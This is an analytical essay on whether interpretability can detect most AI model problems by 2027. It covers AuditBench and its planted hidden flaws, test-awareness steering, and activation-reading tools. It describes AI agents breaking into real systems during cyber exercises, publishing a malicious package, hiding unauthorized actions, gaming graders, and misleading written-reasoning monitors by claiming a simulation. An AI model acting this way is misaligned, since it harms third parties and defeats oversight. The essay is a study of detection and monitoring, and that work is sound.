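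He also made a prediction that is easier to test, saying he would be "shocked" if probes could give more than 99% confidence when detecting things in unfamiliar data on new generations of models. A laboratory could test this by finalizing a deception probe in advance and running it on a model released later. By the rule for clean tests, the probe would have to catch about 300 independent cases of deception without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. It would also have to raise few false alarms on honest answers.

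The 300 cases are hard to find. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model tries to make somebody believe something false to achieve some outcome. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be acting by reflex, like an opossum playing dead, rather than trying to influence what Alice believes. A model told to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions, and some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so that its false statement is honest. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the model adjusts its behaviour to what its target believes.

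Researchers could use a model's written reasoning to label examples of deception, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think this is sound for current models. It may stop working for the later models that Nanda's prediction is about. Until researchers have better examples, a laboratory's announcement of a 99% reliable deception detector would not settle whether Nanda was wrong, because critics could dispute the labels.

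## Anthropic's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027

Nanda was replying partly to Dario Amodei. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published the month before, on 24 April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "a goal of getting to 'interpretability can reliably detect most model problems' by 2027". The inner quotation marks make the phrase look like the name of a milestone, but Amodei didn't explain where the phrase came from or how to tell whether Anthropic had reached the milestone.

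### A goal, an aspiration and a bet

The same essay contains two bigger hopes without a 2027 deadline. Amodei's "long-run aspiration" was a "brain scan" for state-of-the-art models, a checkup with a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues, including tendencies to lie, power-seeking, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and the model's general strengths and weaknesses. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, much as a doctor uses an MRI to diagnose a disease and then check whether treatment is working.

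He also said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability, on its current trajectory, would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even the most capable models within five to ten years. He called this an "MRI for AI."

| | What interpretability would do | By when | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Reliably detect most model problems" | "By 2027" | An aim, with no probability attached |
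| "Brain scan" | Very probably identify a wide range of issues in a state-of-the-art model | No date | An aspiration |
| "MRI for AI" | Reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI | April 2030 to April 2035 | A forecast |

It isn't clear how the goal and the bet fit together, because a tool that reliably detects most problems sounds much like a reliable way to diagnose them. Detection may be easier than diagnosis, just as a thermometer can help detect many infections without identifying them. The bet also covers "even very advanced AI", and the goal may not. Anthropic may also have been aiming to get there sooner than its chief executive expected, as is normal for a goal.

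Amodei was optimistic because, in the previous year, Anthropic's researchers had begun to trace circuits. In one circuit, a feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, which then combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". But they had found only a few circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. He also conceded that a complete set of features and circuits would still leave a gap between theory and practical use.

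The dates matter because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". If such systems arrived at the end of 2027, developers would be without the MRI for more than two years if it was ready in April 2030, and for more than seven if it took until 2035. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, part of which they could use for interpretability. That lead would nearly cover the wait in the best case but make little difference in the worst. Of the three statements, only the goal had a date early enough to help with the first such systems.

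### Decoding AI by 2027

Many reports conflated these statements. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, gave the goal correctly in the opening sentence, but the headline greatly overstated it. TechCrunch's *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models by 2027* had the same mismatch. The full headline of ITdaily's *Brain Scan for AI* gave 2027 as the date for the brain scan, and Techi's *Cracking the Black Box* said that Anthropic planned "full AI transparency" by that year. By contrast, VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* quoted the sentence.

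Gülen also wrote that brain scans could take five to ten years. This departs less from the essay, since Amodei used the MRI comparison for both the aspiration and the bet, and may have had the same tool in mind. Strad, a recent graduate who summarised the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, left out the date and described a scan that would reliably check for "any misaligned behaviors", a far stronger claim than detecting "most" problems.

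Anthropic could meet its goal of detecting most model problems by 2027 without decoding its models, because a tool can detect a problem without explaining what caused it. That result could still disappoint people who had read only the headlines.

### What the words leave open

The goal sets no detection rate for "reliably". In a footnote, Amodei compared looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but is "very obviously unreliable". Interpretability presumably has to do better than that, but this could mean a detection rate of 60% or 99.9%.

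A reliable tool can also become unreliable. Amodei wanted developers to treat interpretability as a hidden exam and to be very hesitant to train a model directly on its results. He warned that even using the results too often to guide changes in training would gradually make the test less reliable. Suppose a scan misses one flaw in ten, and a developer keeps retraining a model that fails it. If each new version still has the flaw but has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The scan's miss rate hasn't changed, but the developer has in effect searched for a version whose flaw it misses.

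"Most" must mean more than half, but it isn't clear whether Anthropic would count individual cases or kinds of problem. Suppose that 60 of 100 flawed models flatter their users, and the other 40 are split evenly between cheating on tasks, hiding their abilities, lying about their reasoning and seeking power. A tool that detects only flattery would find 60% of the cases. A tool that detects everything except flattery would find only 40%, but these would include four of the five kinds of problem, and probably all the most serious ones. The first tool would meet the goal only if Amodei was counting cases, and the second only if he was counting kinds.

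The term "model problems" could be very broad. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei discusses deception and power-seeking, jailbreaks, dangerous knowledge and ordinary mistakes. A developer could catch most of these problems without finding any deceptive models. He thought nobody had yet found dangerous behaviour emerging more naturally, or a general intent to deceive people to gain power. If no model has such an intent, a tool's failure to detect one doesn't show whether the tool works.

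He also didn't specify whose models the goal covers. One of his earlier forecasts was ambiguous in the same way. Early in 2025, as Kahn (2026) recalled in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, he predicted that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. This was largely true at Anthropic, but the share at most other businesses was about 20 to 40%. Similarly, a tool that works on Claude, with full access to its weights and training data, could satisfy Anthropic without helping anyone who has to check another developer's model.

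The date can also be read in two ways. Strictly, "by 2027" means before the year begins, so the goal is due on 1 January 2027, less than four weeks from early December 2026. AiNews.com's *Anthropic CEO* uses this meaning in its headline, which refers to understanding AI models "Before 2027". Read loosely, the phrase gives Anthropic until 31 December 2027. Anthropic set a more exact target date, 1 January 2027, for its goal of finding ways around its own safeguards, and announced in October 2026 that it had finished early.

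The goal is for interpretability to detect most model problems, but it doesn't specify whether other methods may help. Suppose auditors find 12 of 20 planted flaws using behavioural tests, 6 using interpretability alone, and 17 using both. Interpretability falls well short of the goal if it has to succeed alone, but meets it if it only has to be part of a successful audit, even though behavioural tests alone found 12 flaws. Amodei noted that interpretability was not the only way to reduce risk, and he expected developers to use it together with techniques for training and aligning models. But he also wanted it to serve as an independent check, which is a reason to measure what it can find on its own.

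That measurement is becoming more important, because interpretability would have to detect more by itself if a model's text revealed less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How many flaws a test would need

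Anthropic could settle much of this with a test. One team would plant flaws in copies of a model, one flaw per copy, and a second team would look for them using only interpretability. If the second team could find only half of such flaws, it would find five out of five about 3% of the time. Five successes in a row would therefore show, at 95% confidence, that the true detection rate is above 50%. In general, *n* successes in a row support a rate above *p* at that confidence when *p*ⁿ is at most 0.05. If the team missed even one flaw, it would need considerably more trials to reach the same conclusion.

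| Detection rate to show, at 95% confidence | Planted flaws needed with no misses | Planted flaws needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

Testing "most" in its weakest sense therefore takes little work. If "reliably" means 99%, the test requires about 300 flawed models. Planting several flaws in each model would save work, but the calculation assumes that the results are independent, and a tool that has found one flaw in a model may find the next more easily.

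Amodei's wording sets no limit on false alarms, so a tool that flagged every model would satisfy it. A useful test would also have to include models without serious flaws. Suppose that 2% of models have a serious flaw, and that a scan catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the scan would flag 18 of the 20 flawed ones and 49 of the 980 others, so only 18 of its 67 flags, or about 27%, would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8%.

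A clean result from the same scan is more informative. Of the 933 models that pass, two have the flaw, so passing lowers the chance of a flaw from 2% to about 0.2%. That would help a developer decide whether to release a model, although one chance in 500 may still be too high for a developer who needs to rule out a catastrophe.

The brain scan would be more prone to false alarms because it is supposed to look for a wide range of issues. If it ran 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 64% of sound models at least once.

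Models known to be free of problems are also hard to find. Showing that a scan's false alarm rate is below 5% would take 59 such models without a false alarm, and nobody can certify that many large models. When a scan flags a model believed to be sound, the researchers may have found an error in their tool or an unknown flaw in the model.

### Planted and natural flaws

All these calculations assume that the planted flaws are a fair sample of the flaws that matter, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Teams usually plant a flaw by training the model hard on one bad habit, which may leave a stronger trace than a tendency that forms gradually during ordinary training. They can plant only flaws that somebody has thought of, and the people searching know that there may be something to find. But a team can also train the model to hide its flaw, which might make the flaw harder to find than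 a natural one.

Suppose a tool catches 90% of flaws that resemble the planted ones and 30% of those that don't. If half of natural flaws resemble the planted ones, it catches 60% of natural flaws. If only a fifth do, it catches 42%, less than half, even though it still scores 90% on planted flaws.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei answers a similar objection, that researchers get models to misbehave by putting them in contrived situations that practically invite it. He replies that ordinary training may create similar situations, and that developers may notice this only in retrospect. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in real production training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, concluded that it must be a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways.

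This is a good reason to take artificial experiments seriously as warnings, but a weaker reason to rely on them for measuring a detector, because two models can misbehave in the same way for different internal reasons. It suggests a better test, in which researchers let flaws develop in realistic training environments instead of teaching them directly. But Amodei thinks there are probably a vast number of such traps, some of which may become evident only when it is too late, so even that test would cover only those already found.

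Developers could also test interpretability on flaws that nobody planted. Before releasing a model, they would list the problems that interpretability found, then check how many of the problems discovered by users and researchers over the following year were on that list. This test would leave out any problem that stayed hidden for the whole year, and those are the problems Amodei most wanted interpretability to find.

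### What Amodei and Anthropic have said since

Since April 2025, neither Amodei nor Anthropic appears to have defined the goal, changed its date or withdrawn it. When Amodei discussed interpretability again in January 2026, he described what it could already do and what it could do "in principle", such as working out how a model would act in a situation that nobody can set up. He compared this to opening a watch that still ticks normally and finding the part that will fail next month. He did not mention 2027 in that discussion. Interpretability had become one of several independent ways to make AI safe, along with training, monitoring and coordination between companies and governments.

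The dated goal in that essay was about training rather than detection. He thought it was a feasible goal for 2026 to train Claude so that it "almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution", the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Checking this would still require detection, because Anthropic can't know that Claude almost never violates its constitution unless it can find the violations.

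Amodei still thought there was a "decent chance" that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields was only one or two years away, and a very strong chance that it would arrive within the next few years. Kahn reported this as a prediction that AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years, leaving out the uncertainty much as the headlines of 2025 had. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI had progressed about as he expected, give or take a year or two. That is very accurate for a forecast of this kind, but the margin is as long as the whole period he had given Anthropic to meet its goal.

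By September 2026, Amodei wanted more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow down and argued that even an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei named interpretability as one of four areas that would benefit from the delay. This suggests that he didn't expect the work to be nearly finished by January, though Anthropic could still have been about to meet its goal, since a tool that detects most problems would still miss some.

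The essay also showed that Amodei had changed his mind. In April 2025, he had compared slowing the industry down to stopping a freight train with your toe. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might just make it possible, and that such evidence would most likely come from interpretability. Other evidence persuaded him in 2026. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had shown they were dangerous by attacking the AI platform Hugging Face and trying to hack the program that graded them.

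In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI improving itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well developers can look inside it, but he did not make interpretability a separate principle. In 2025 he had opposed making companies perform an "AI MRI" because it wasn't clear what a law should require them to do.

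Anthropic has since adopted a separate, dated goal for using interpretability in its alignment assessments. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the company's interpretability team, which once aimed mainly to understand models fully, now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within six to eighteen months. Part of that work is catching misaligned behaviour as it happens, which is close to what Amodei had asked for. Research that takes six to eighteen months from that date will arrive between June 2027 and June 2028, too late for the strict deadline and only partly in time for the loose one.

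## What interpretability could detect by December 2026

Experiments with planted flaws provide the clearest evidence on whether interpretability can detect most model problems. Evidence from real models matters more but is harder to turn into a detection rate.

### From one planted flaw to fifty-six models

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues reported an exercise in which four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. The objective was to exploit weaknesses in how the model's training rewarded it, and the researchers had trained the model to conceal this. Three of the teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

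Three of the four teams succeeded, which is compatible at 95% confidence with a true success rate of about 19% to 99%. All four teams were looking for the same thing in the same model. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the exercise does not measure what they would have found with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) alone.

Such exercises are hard to repeat because people who know the answer can't take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI system as the auditor and building many more flawed models for it to examine. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and gave each copy one of 14 flaws. Some flaws, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular settings. One version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everybody else normally, and another subtly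 favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

The researchers planted each flaw in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that displayed the flaw, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another set on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models readily disclosed the flaw when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. The milder training used examples of answers that did not reveal the flaw, and the harsher training also penalised answers that did. Combining 14 flaws with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

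The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with its target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the flaw, and another model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran each tool 16 times on each target, or 896 times in all.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it named the flaw |
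|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The target's continuations of raw text, from many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Messages the target wrote in the user's place, from many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Replies whose opening words a helper had chosen, from many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's automated behavioural auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The study's three best tools need no access to the target's activations. In each, a helper model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them all and gives the auditor the results. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

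The five white-box tools helped in one of the four groups of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The models in that group had learned their flaws from documents and received the milder training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference for models that had learned their flaws from conversations and received the same training. In the two groups that received the harsher training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 points. The gains and losses nearly cancel across all 56 models.

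This average slightly understates how much interpretability helped, because steering towards honesty did so badly. Models steered this way often reported flaws they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. The other four tools alone would have added roughly three points.

SAEs gave little benefit in any group, though they helped with one flaw, a bias against regulating AI. In one model, the auditor found this bias in 1 of 16 runs using only chat and in 8 of 16 when it could see which SAE features were active. With each of two behavioural tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16. The researchers had also used this model while adjusting their tools, so it is a favourable example.

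None of the white-box interpretability tools helped to find the flaw in the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers, but another method did. When the model had to write the user's next message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the auditor to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and it found the flaw in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

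Some failures were the auditor's fault. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. One of its SAE features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor saw this feature and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better auditor might make better use of the same features, though it would presumably also make better use of the behavioural tools.

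AuditBench tests the word "most" more directly than the other results do, because it has a known number of flaws of many kinds. Interpretability tools don't find most of them. The best behavioural tool passes 50%, but only under generous rules: the auditor gets ten guesses, isn't penalised for wrong ones, and never has to examine a sound model. Repeating an audit raises the chance of a correct guess but doesn't solve the problem of wrong guesses. Using only chat, the auditor noticed in 17 of 64 runs that a model deferred to users who were wrong. If every run had that same chance, ten runs would find the flaw at least once about 95% of the time, but they would also produce a hundred guesses, and a real auditor has no answer key for checking which one is right.

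The benchmark may overstate or understate how well white-box tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes only a small, easily readable part of a model's activations, which supports the worry that planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. They also mention an earlier exercise in which auditors who could see only outputs failed to identify models that were underperforming on purpose. That exercise shows a weakness of behavioural testing, but a separate experiment would be needed to show that examining the models' internals would have worked better.

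### Models that describe activations in words

The white-box tools that did best in AuditBench were activation oracles and a form of steering derived from confessions. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require an auditor to choose a concept in advance, and unlike an SAE, it doesn't require working out labels for millions of features. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the target model 50 general questions, recorded its activations at one layer, and queried the oracle five times about every token.

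The oracle beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 flaws, and it led the auditor to the bias against regulation in 14 of 16 runs. This is a demanding test, because a description has to be accurate enough to help someone find the flaw. But an oracle always produces an answer, and a fluent answer may be a guess based on the topic of the conversation. The raw descriptions were so long and noisy that the researchers had to filter them in several stages before the auditor could use them.

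A related method includes a check on how much of an activation its description captures. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the model under study, one to turn activations **h** into text and the other to turn that text back into activations **ĥ**. Training rewards the pair for making **ĥ** close to **h**. An SAE also compresses and reconstructs activations, but it reconstructs them from a list of active features, while this method uses only a paragraph that people can read.

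This training doesn't reward the paragraph for being true. If a model is writing about whether a website is genuine, for example, a description that mentions a genuine website may help to reconstruct the activations whichever answer the model has reached. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explicitly train for faithful explanations, but in tests on three Claude models they found that the explanations became more informative during training. For instance, the explanations could identify a user's occupation when the conversation only implied it.

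They also gave these autoencoders to AI auditors investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. These auditors did better than those with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data, unlike the successful teams in the March 2025 exercise, who had that data. Because the test covered only one model, it shows that the method can find a planted flaw but provides little evidence of how many it would miss.

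### Recognising a test without mentioning it

In the best-known use of interpretability on a real model, Lindsey's team at Anthropic studied evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They steered the model against its internal representation of being tested to see whether it would behave worse. The measured rate of misbehaviour reportedly rose from 0% to about 8%.

An auditor who read only the outputs would have found no problems. The experiment suggests that some of this good behaviour depended on the model recognising the test, which behavioural methods struggle to establish. It is weaker evidence about how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. Steering might make a model behave badly for reasons unrelated to tests, so the proper comparison is with equally strong steering in arbitrary directions. Steering a model away from a thought also doesn't put it in the same state as a model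 that never had the thought.

Nanda used this work as the opening example in the case for more practical research. It fits because the team needed only a direction good enough to steer Sonnet with and an alignment audit whose results the steering might change. They did not need a complete list of Sonnet's features or an account of how the network detects a test.

Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders in their pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the case studies with other methods, including different interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. Agreement between methods matters because researchers can't check a finding about a model's beliefs against a known answer, as they can with the flaw planted in an AuditBench model.

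These discoveries in real models improve the rest of the audit by showing which clean results deserve less trust. But they all concern one kind of problem, the kind researchers had the most reason to look for. In January 2026, an early version of the same Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' computers during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic found out only after August, when it scanned a batch of transcripts it had overlooked.

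### The break-ins that transcript scans found

That was one of four such incidents that Anthropic later assessed. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which means hacking into a mock system to retrieve a secret. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Anthropic found the incidents by searching records of what its models had written and done. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan identified 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic did not use interpretability to find them, and it says its auditing before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

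The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a fifth case by investigating its own tests. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute catalogued. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such action in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), which leaves one of the 79 runs with other models. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then standard in its cybersecurity tests.

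No detector was running in these five cases, so it would be unfair to count them as failures of detection. A tool for reading activations can detect problems only in the situations where researchers run it, and Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. But a company that wants to detect most model problems also has to think of the right situations to test, and better tools for reading activations don't help with that.

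### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

Anthropic used interpretability afterwards to investigate why the models had acted as they did. The most worrying case again involved Mythos 5. To reach its target, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It spent most of the session getting an account there, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. All of them probably belonged to security companies that check new software, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter the company's live database. Throughout, the model mostly wrote that the internet around it was simulated.

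Most of the evidence about whether the model believed this came from behavioural experiments. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time with or without them. Only a line explicitly stating that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

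The white-box evidence supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in ordinary text. Where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the activations at 11.6% of positions resembled those that precede words such as "perhaps" and "probably", although no such words appeared. The figure was 8.2% in comparable sentences, so about 70% of the apparent hesitation would have been there anyway.

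The natural language autoencoders gave a stronger signal. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation, their descriptions of its activations indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic counted only cases where the surrounding text did not raise the question, since the autoencoder might otherwise have been repeating the text. The 19% figure would be easier to interpret with a measure of how often the descriptions also call actual simulations real.

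Anthropic also paused the transcript to ask the model whether it was doing harm, and applied the autoencoders to its answers. In 103 of 2,430 reassuring answers, about 4%, the autoencoders' descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was rationalising, as in "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, and would probably have continued, so this could simply be a fair description of the text.

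A second incident allowed a better comparison. An unreleased research model had broken into outside systems after its intended target shut down. Asked whether it would go on if it knew that the target was real, the model gave the right answer in 225 of 300 replies, but still carried on in 210 of those. Ten of the 210 contained a stable sign of rationalisation. Anthropic looked for the same sign in replies where the model accepted that its target was real and stopped, and found none it considered reliable. That is the right control, but it needs many replies to be informative. The model did not carry on in the other 15 of the 225 replies, and at a rate of one in 21, a set that small would contain no sign of rationalisation about half the time by chance.

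Anthropic calls the white-box results on Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own. It trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This ranking seems sensible but awkward, since Anthropic was also trying to find out whether the written reasoning was honest.

The incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 shows how much investigators can learn without tools that read a model's activations. The model wrote openly that it was attacking a real company, whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Its behaviour in replays depended on what it was told about authorisation, though it hardly ever raised the question itself. In the original situation, it took some action against the company's site in about 69% of replays. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and a message from the operator reduced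 it to zero.

In all of these cases, the investigators already had the transcript and knew what had gone wrong. Interpretability helped explain a known problem, which is valuable and may help prevent the next one, but the goal for 2027 was to detect unknown problems.

### When the written reasoning misleads the monitor

The Mythos 5 incident does give a reason for using white-box detection. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's written reasoning after the fact for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because the monitor also treated the environment as simulated after the model repeatedly said it was. A monitor that also checked activations might have detected a mismatch between what the model wrote and what it represented internally.

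Such a monitor's usefulness would depend mainly on how often it raised false alarms. Capture-the-flag exercises are normally simulations, and models presumably often say so. If the autoencoders also reported a "real" environment for 5% of these innocent statements, a run with 234 of them would produce about a dozen false reports. A monitor that flagged a run after a single report would therefore flag nearly every long run. The threshold would have to be an unusually high number of reports, and setting it would require data from many ordinary runs.

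White-box monitoring is also needed in fewer cases than the story suggests. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably catch these behaviours, and the filters on its public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Cutting off internet access, as intended, would have prevented them. White-box monitoring matters most when a harmful action looks innocent from outside and the model's reasoning either hides the harm or isn't written down.

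The last of these conditions is becoming more common, as the findings on Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra indicate. Even a model that hides nothing becomes harder to monitor if it can solve more of a problem before it writes anything, because a reader cannot see the reasoning it did not need to write down.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a technique meant to read some of this unwritten thinking. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, illustrates it with a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. To answer "eight", a person first thinks of a spider. The open model Qwen answers correctly without writing any intermediate steps, so if it also works out "spider" first, that step must be somewhere in its activations.

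Anthropic looked for patterns of activity that influence what a model might say later, even if the model isn't about to say it. For each word in the vocabulary, the Jacobian lens finds the pattern that makes the model more likely to use that word later.

Let **h** be the activations at a middle layer, and **z** the activations at the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. The Jacobian ∂**z**/∂**h** is a table of how much each number in **z** changes when any one number in **h** rises slightly. These rates differ between contexts, so the researchers average them over many positions in text to get one fixed table **J** for the layer. To read new activations from that layer, they multiply them by **J** and convert the result into scores for words, as the model does with its final-layer activations.

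Suppose the lens uses two activations to score two words, "spider" and "crab". Raising the first activation by one unit raises the eventual score for "spider" by 3, and raising the second by one unit lowers it by 1. For "crab", the same changes raise the score by 0.5 and 1. If the activations are (2, 1), the lens gives "spider" 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 and "crab" 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, so its top word is "spider", even if the word the model produces next is "eight".

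An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out **J** and treats the middle layer's activations as if they came from the final layer. It was among the tools that helped auditors little in AuditBench. The Jacobian lens corrects for the usual effect of the layers in between, and unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples of the concept.

Averaging also lets very noisy rates from some positions in a text spoil the table. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each, and combines the tables using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly remove the clusters that give poor readings. In the company's tests, this version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Anthropic presented the work as preliminary.

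Researchers validated the original lens partly by testing for properties they had not selected for. They selected patterns that a model could put into words and found that these patterns also did other jobs that a shared mental workspace would do. In puzzles like the one about the spider, researchers also know what the intermediate step should be, so they can score the lens's readings. They can also intervene by replacing the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant". If the answer changes to "six", the model was probably using the "spider" pattern and the lens was not merely picking up an association.

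None of this gives a rate at which the lens would catch misaligned models. The lens can name the concepts a model is working with, but "payment" and "password" might come up in an honest model as easily as in one trying to steal, and it can't name a plan that takes a sentence to express. A deeper limit is that the lens is defined to find what a model is in a position to say. It could miss a habit that shapes the model's behaviour but that the model can't report, as is the case with many human habits, and better averaging wouldn't fix this.

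### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 puts this kind of work at the centre of the team's plans. Lindsey writes that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year and now include monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does basic science, studying how models think at several levels of description, but full understanding is no longer its first aim.

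Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change almost exactly a year earlier, after disappointing results with SAE probes. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with demand for interpretability work. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and Anthropic needed to investigate these cases and explain them to the public. Such investigations often depend on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey's other reasons are that unwritten thinking is growing and that alignment training often changes a model's behaviour only in narrow settings, which the team wants to be able to anticipate.

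Lindsey's reasons for the update don't imply that full understanding was out of reach. A team could still believe in that long-term aim and decide that it couldn't wait for it. The consequence for detection is much the same either way, because the people best placed to produce a complete account of a Claude model are now mostly doing other work. Enumerative safety depended on such an account and has lost the most likely source of one.

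In the update, Lindsey says that the decline of black-box methods makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitoring. Since the team still listed evaluation as work to be done less than a month before the strict reading of Anthropic's deadline, it probably had not yet established that its monitors caught most problems.

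## Anthropic's dated interpretability goal for October 2026

Anthropic also set itself an interpretability deadline of 1 October 2026, earlier than either reading of "by 2027". By then, it aimed to use interpretability in its models' alignment assessments in a way that added something to behavioural testing. It put this goal on a public list and promised to report how well it had done.

### Public goals that Anthropic may change

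The list is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic introduced in February 2026 with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the Roadmap lists the company's own goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

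Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes these as "not hard commitments" but public goals "against which we will openly grade our progress". Anthropic may change them but says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve it. It must, however, publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers any changes to the Roadmap and any goals it missed.

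Anthropic (2026) gives two reasons in the Roadmap for publishing its goals. Many of the goals require people in different departments to work together, and a public target acts as a "forcing function" that gets them to do so. The company also hopes that other developers will be inspired by its goals to publish their own.

### What the goal asked for

Anthropic set the goal "Upholding Claude's Constitution" on 19 February 2026. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of goals it has completed or changed, has the full wording. Half of the goal was to keep the public version of the constitution consistent with the one Anthropic used internally, and to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for egregious conflicts with the constitution.

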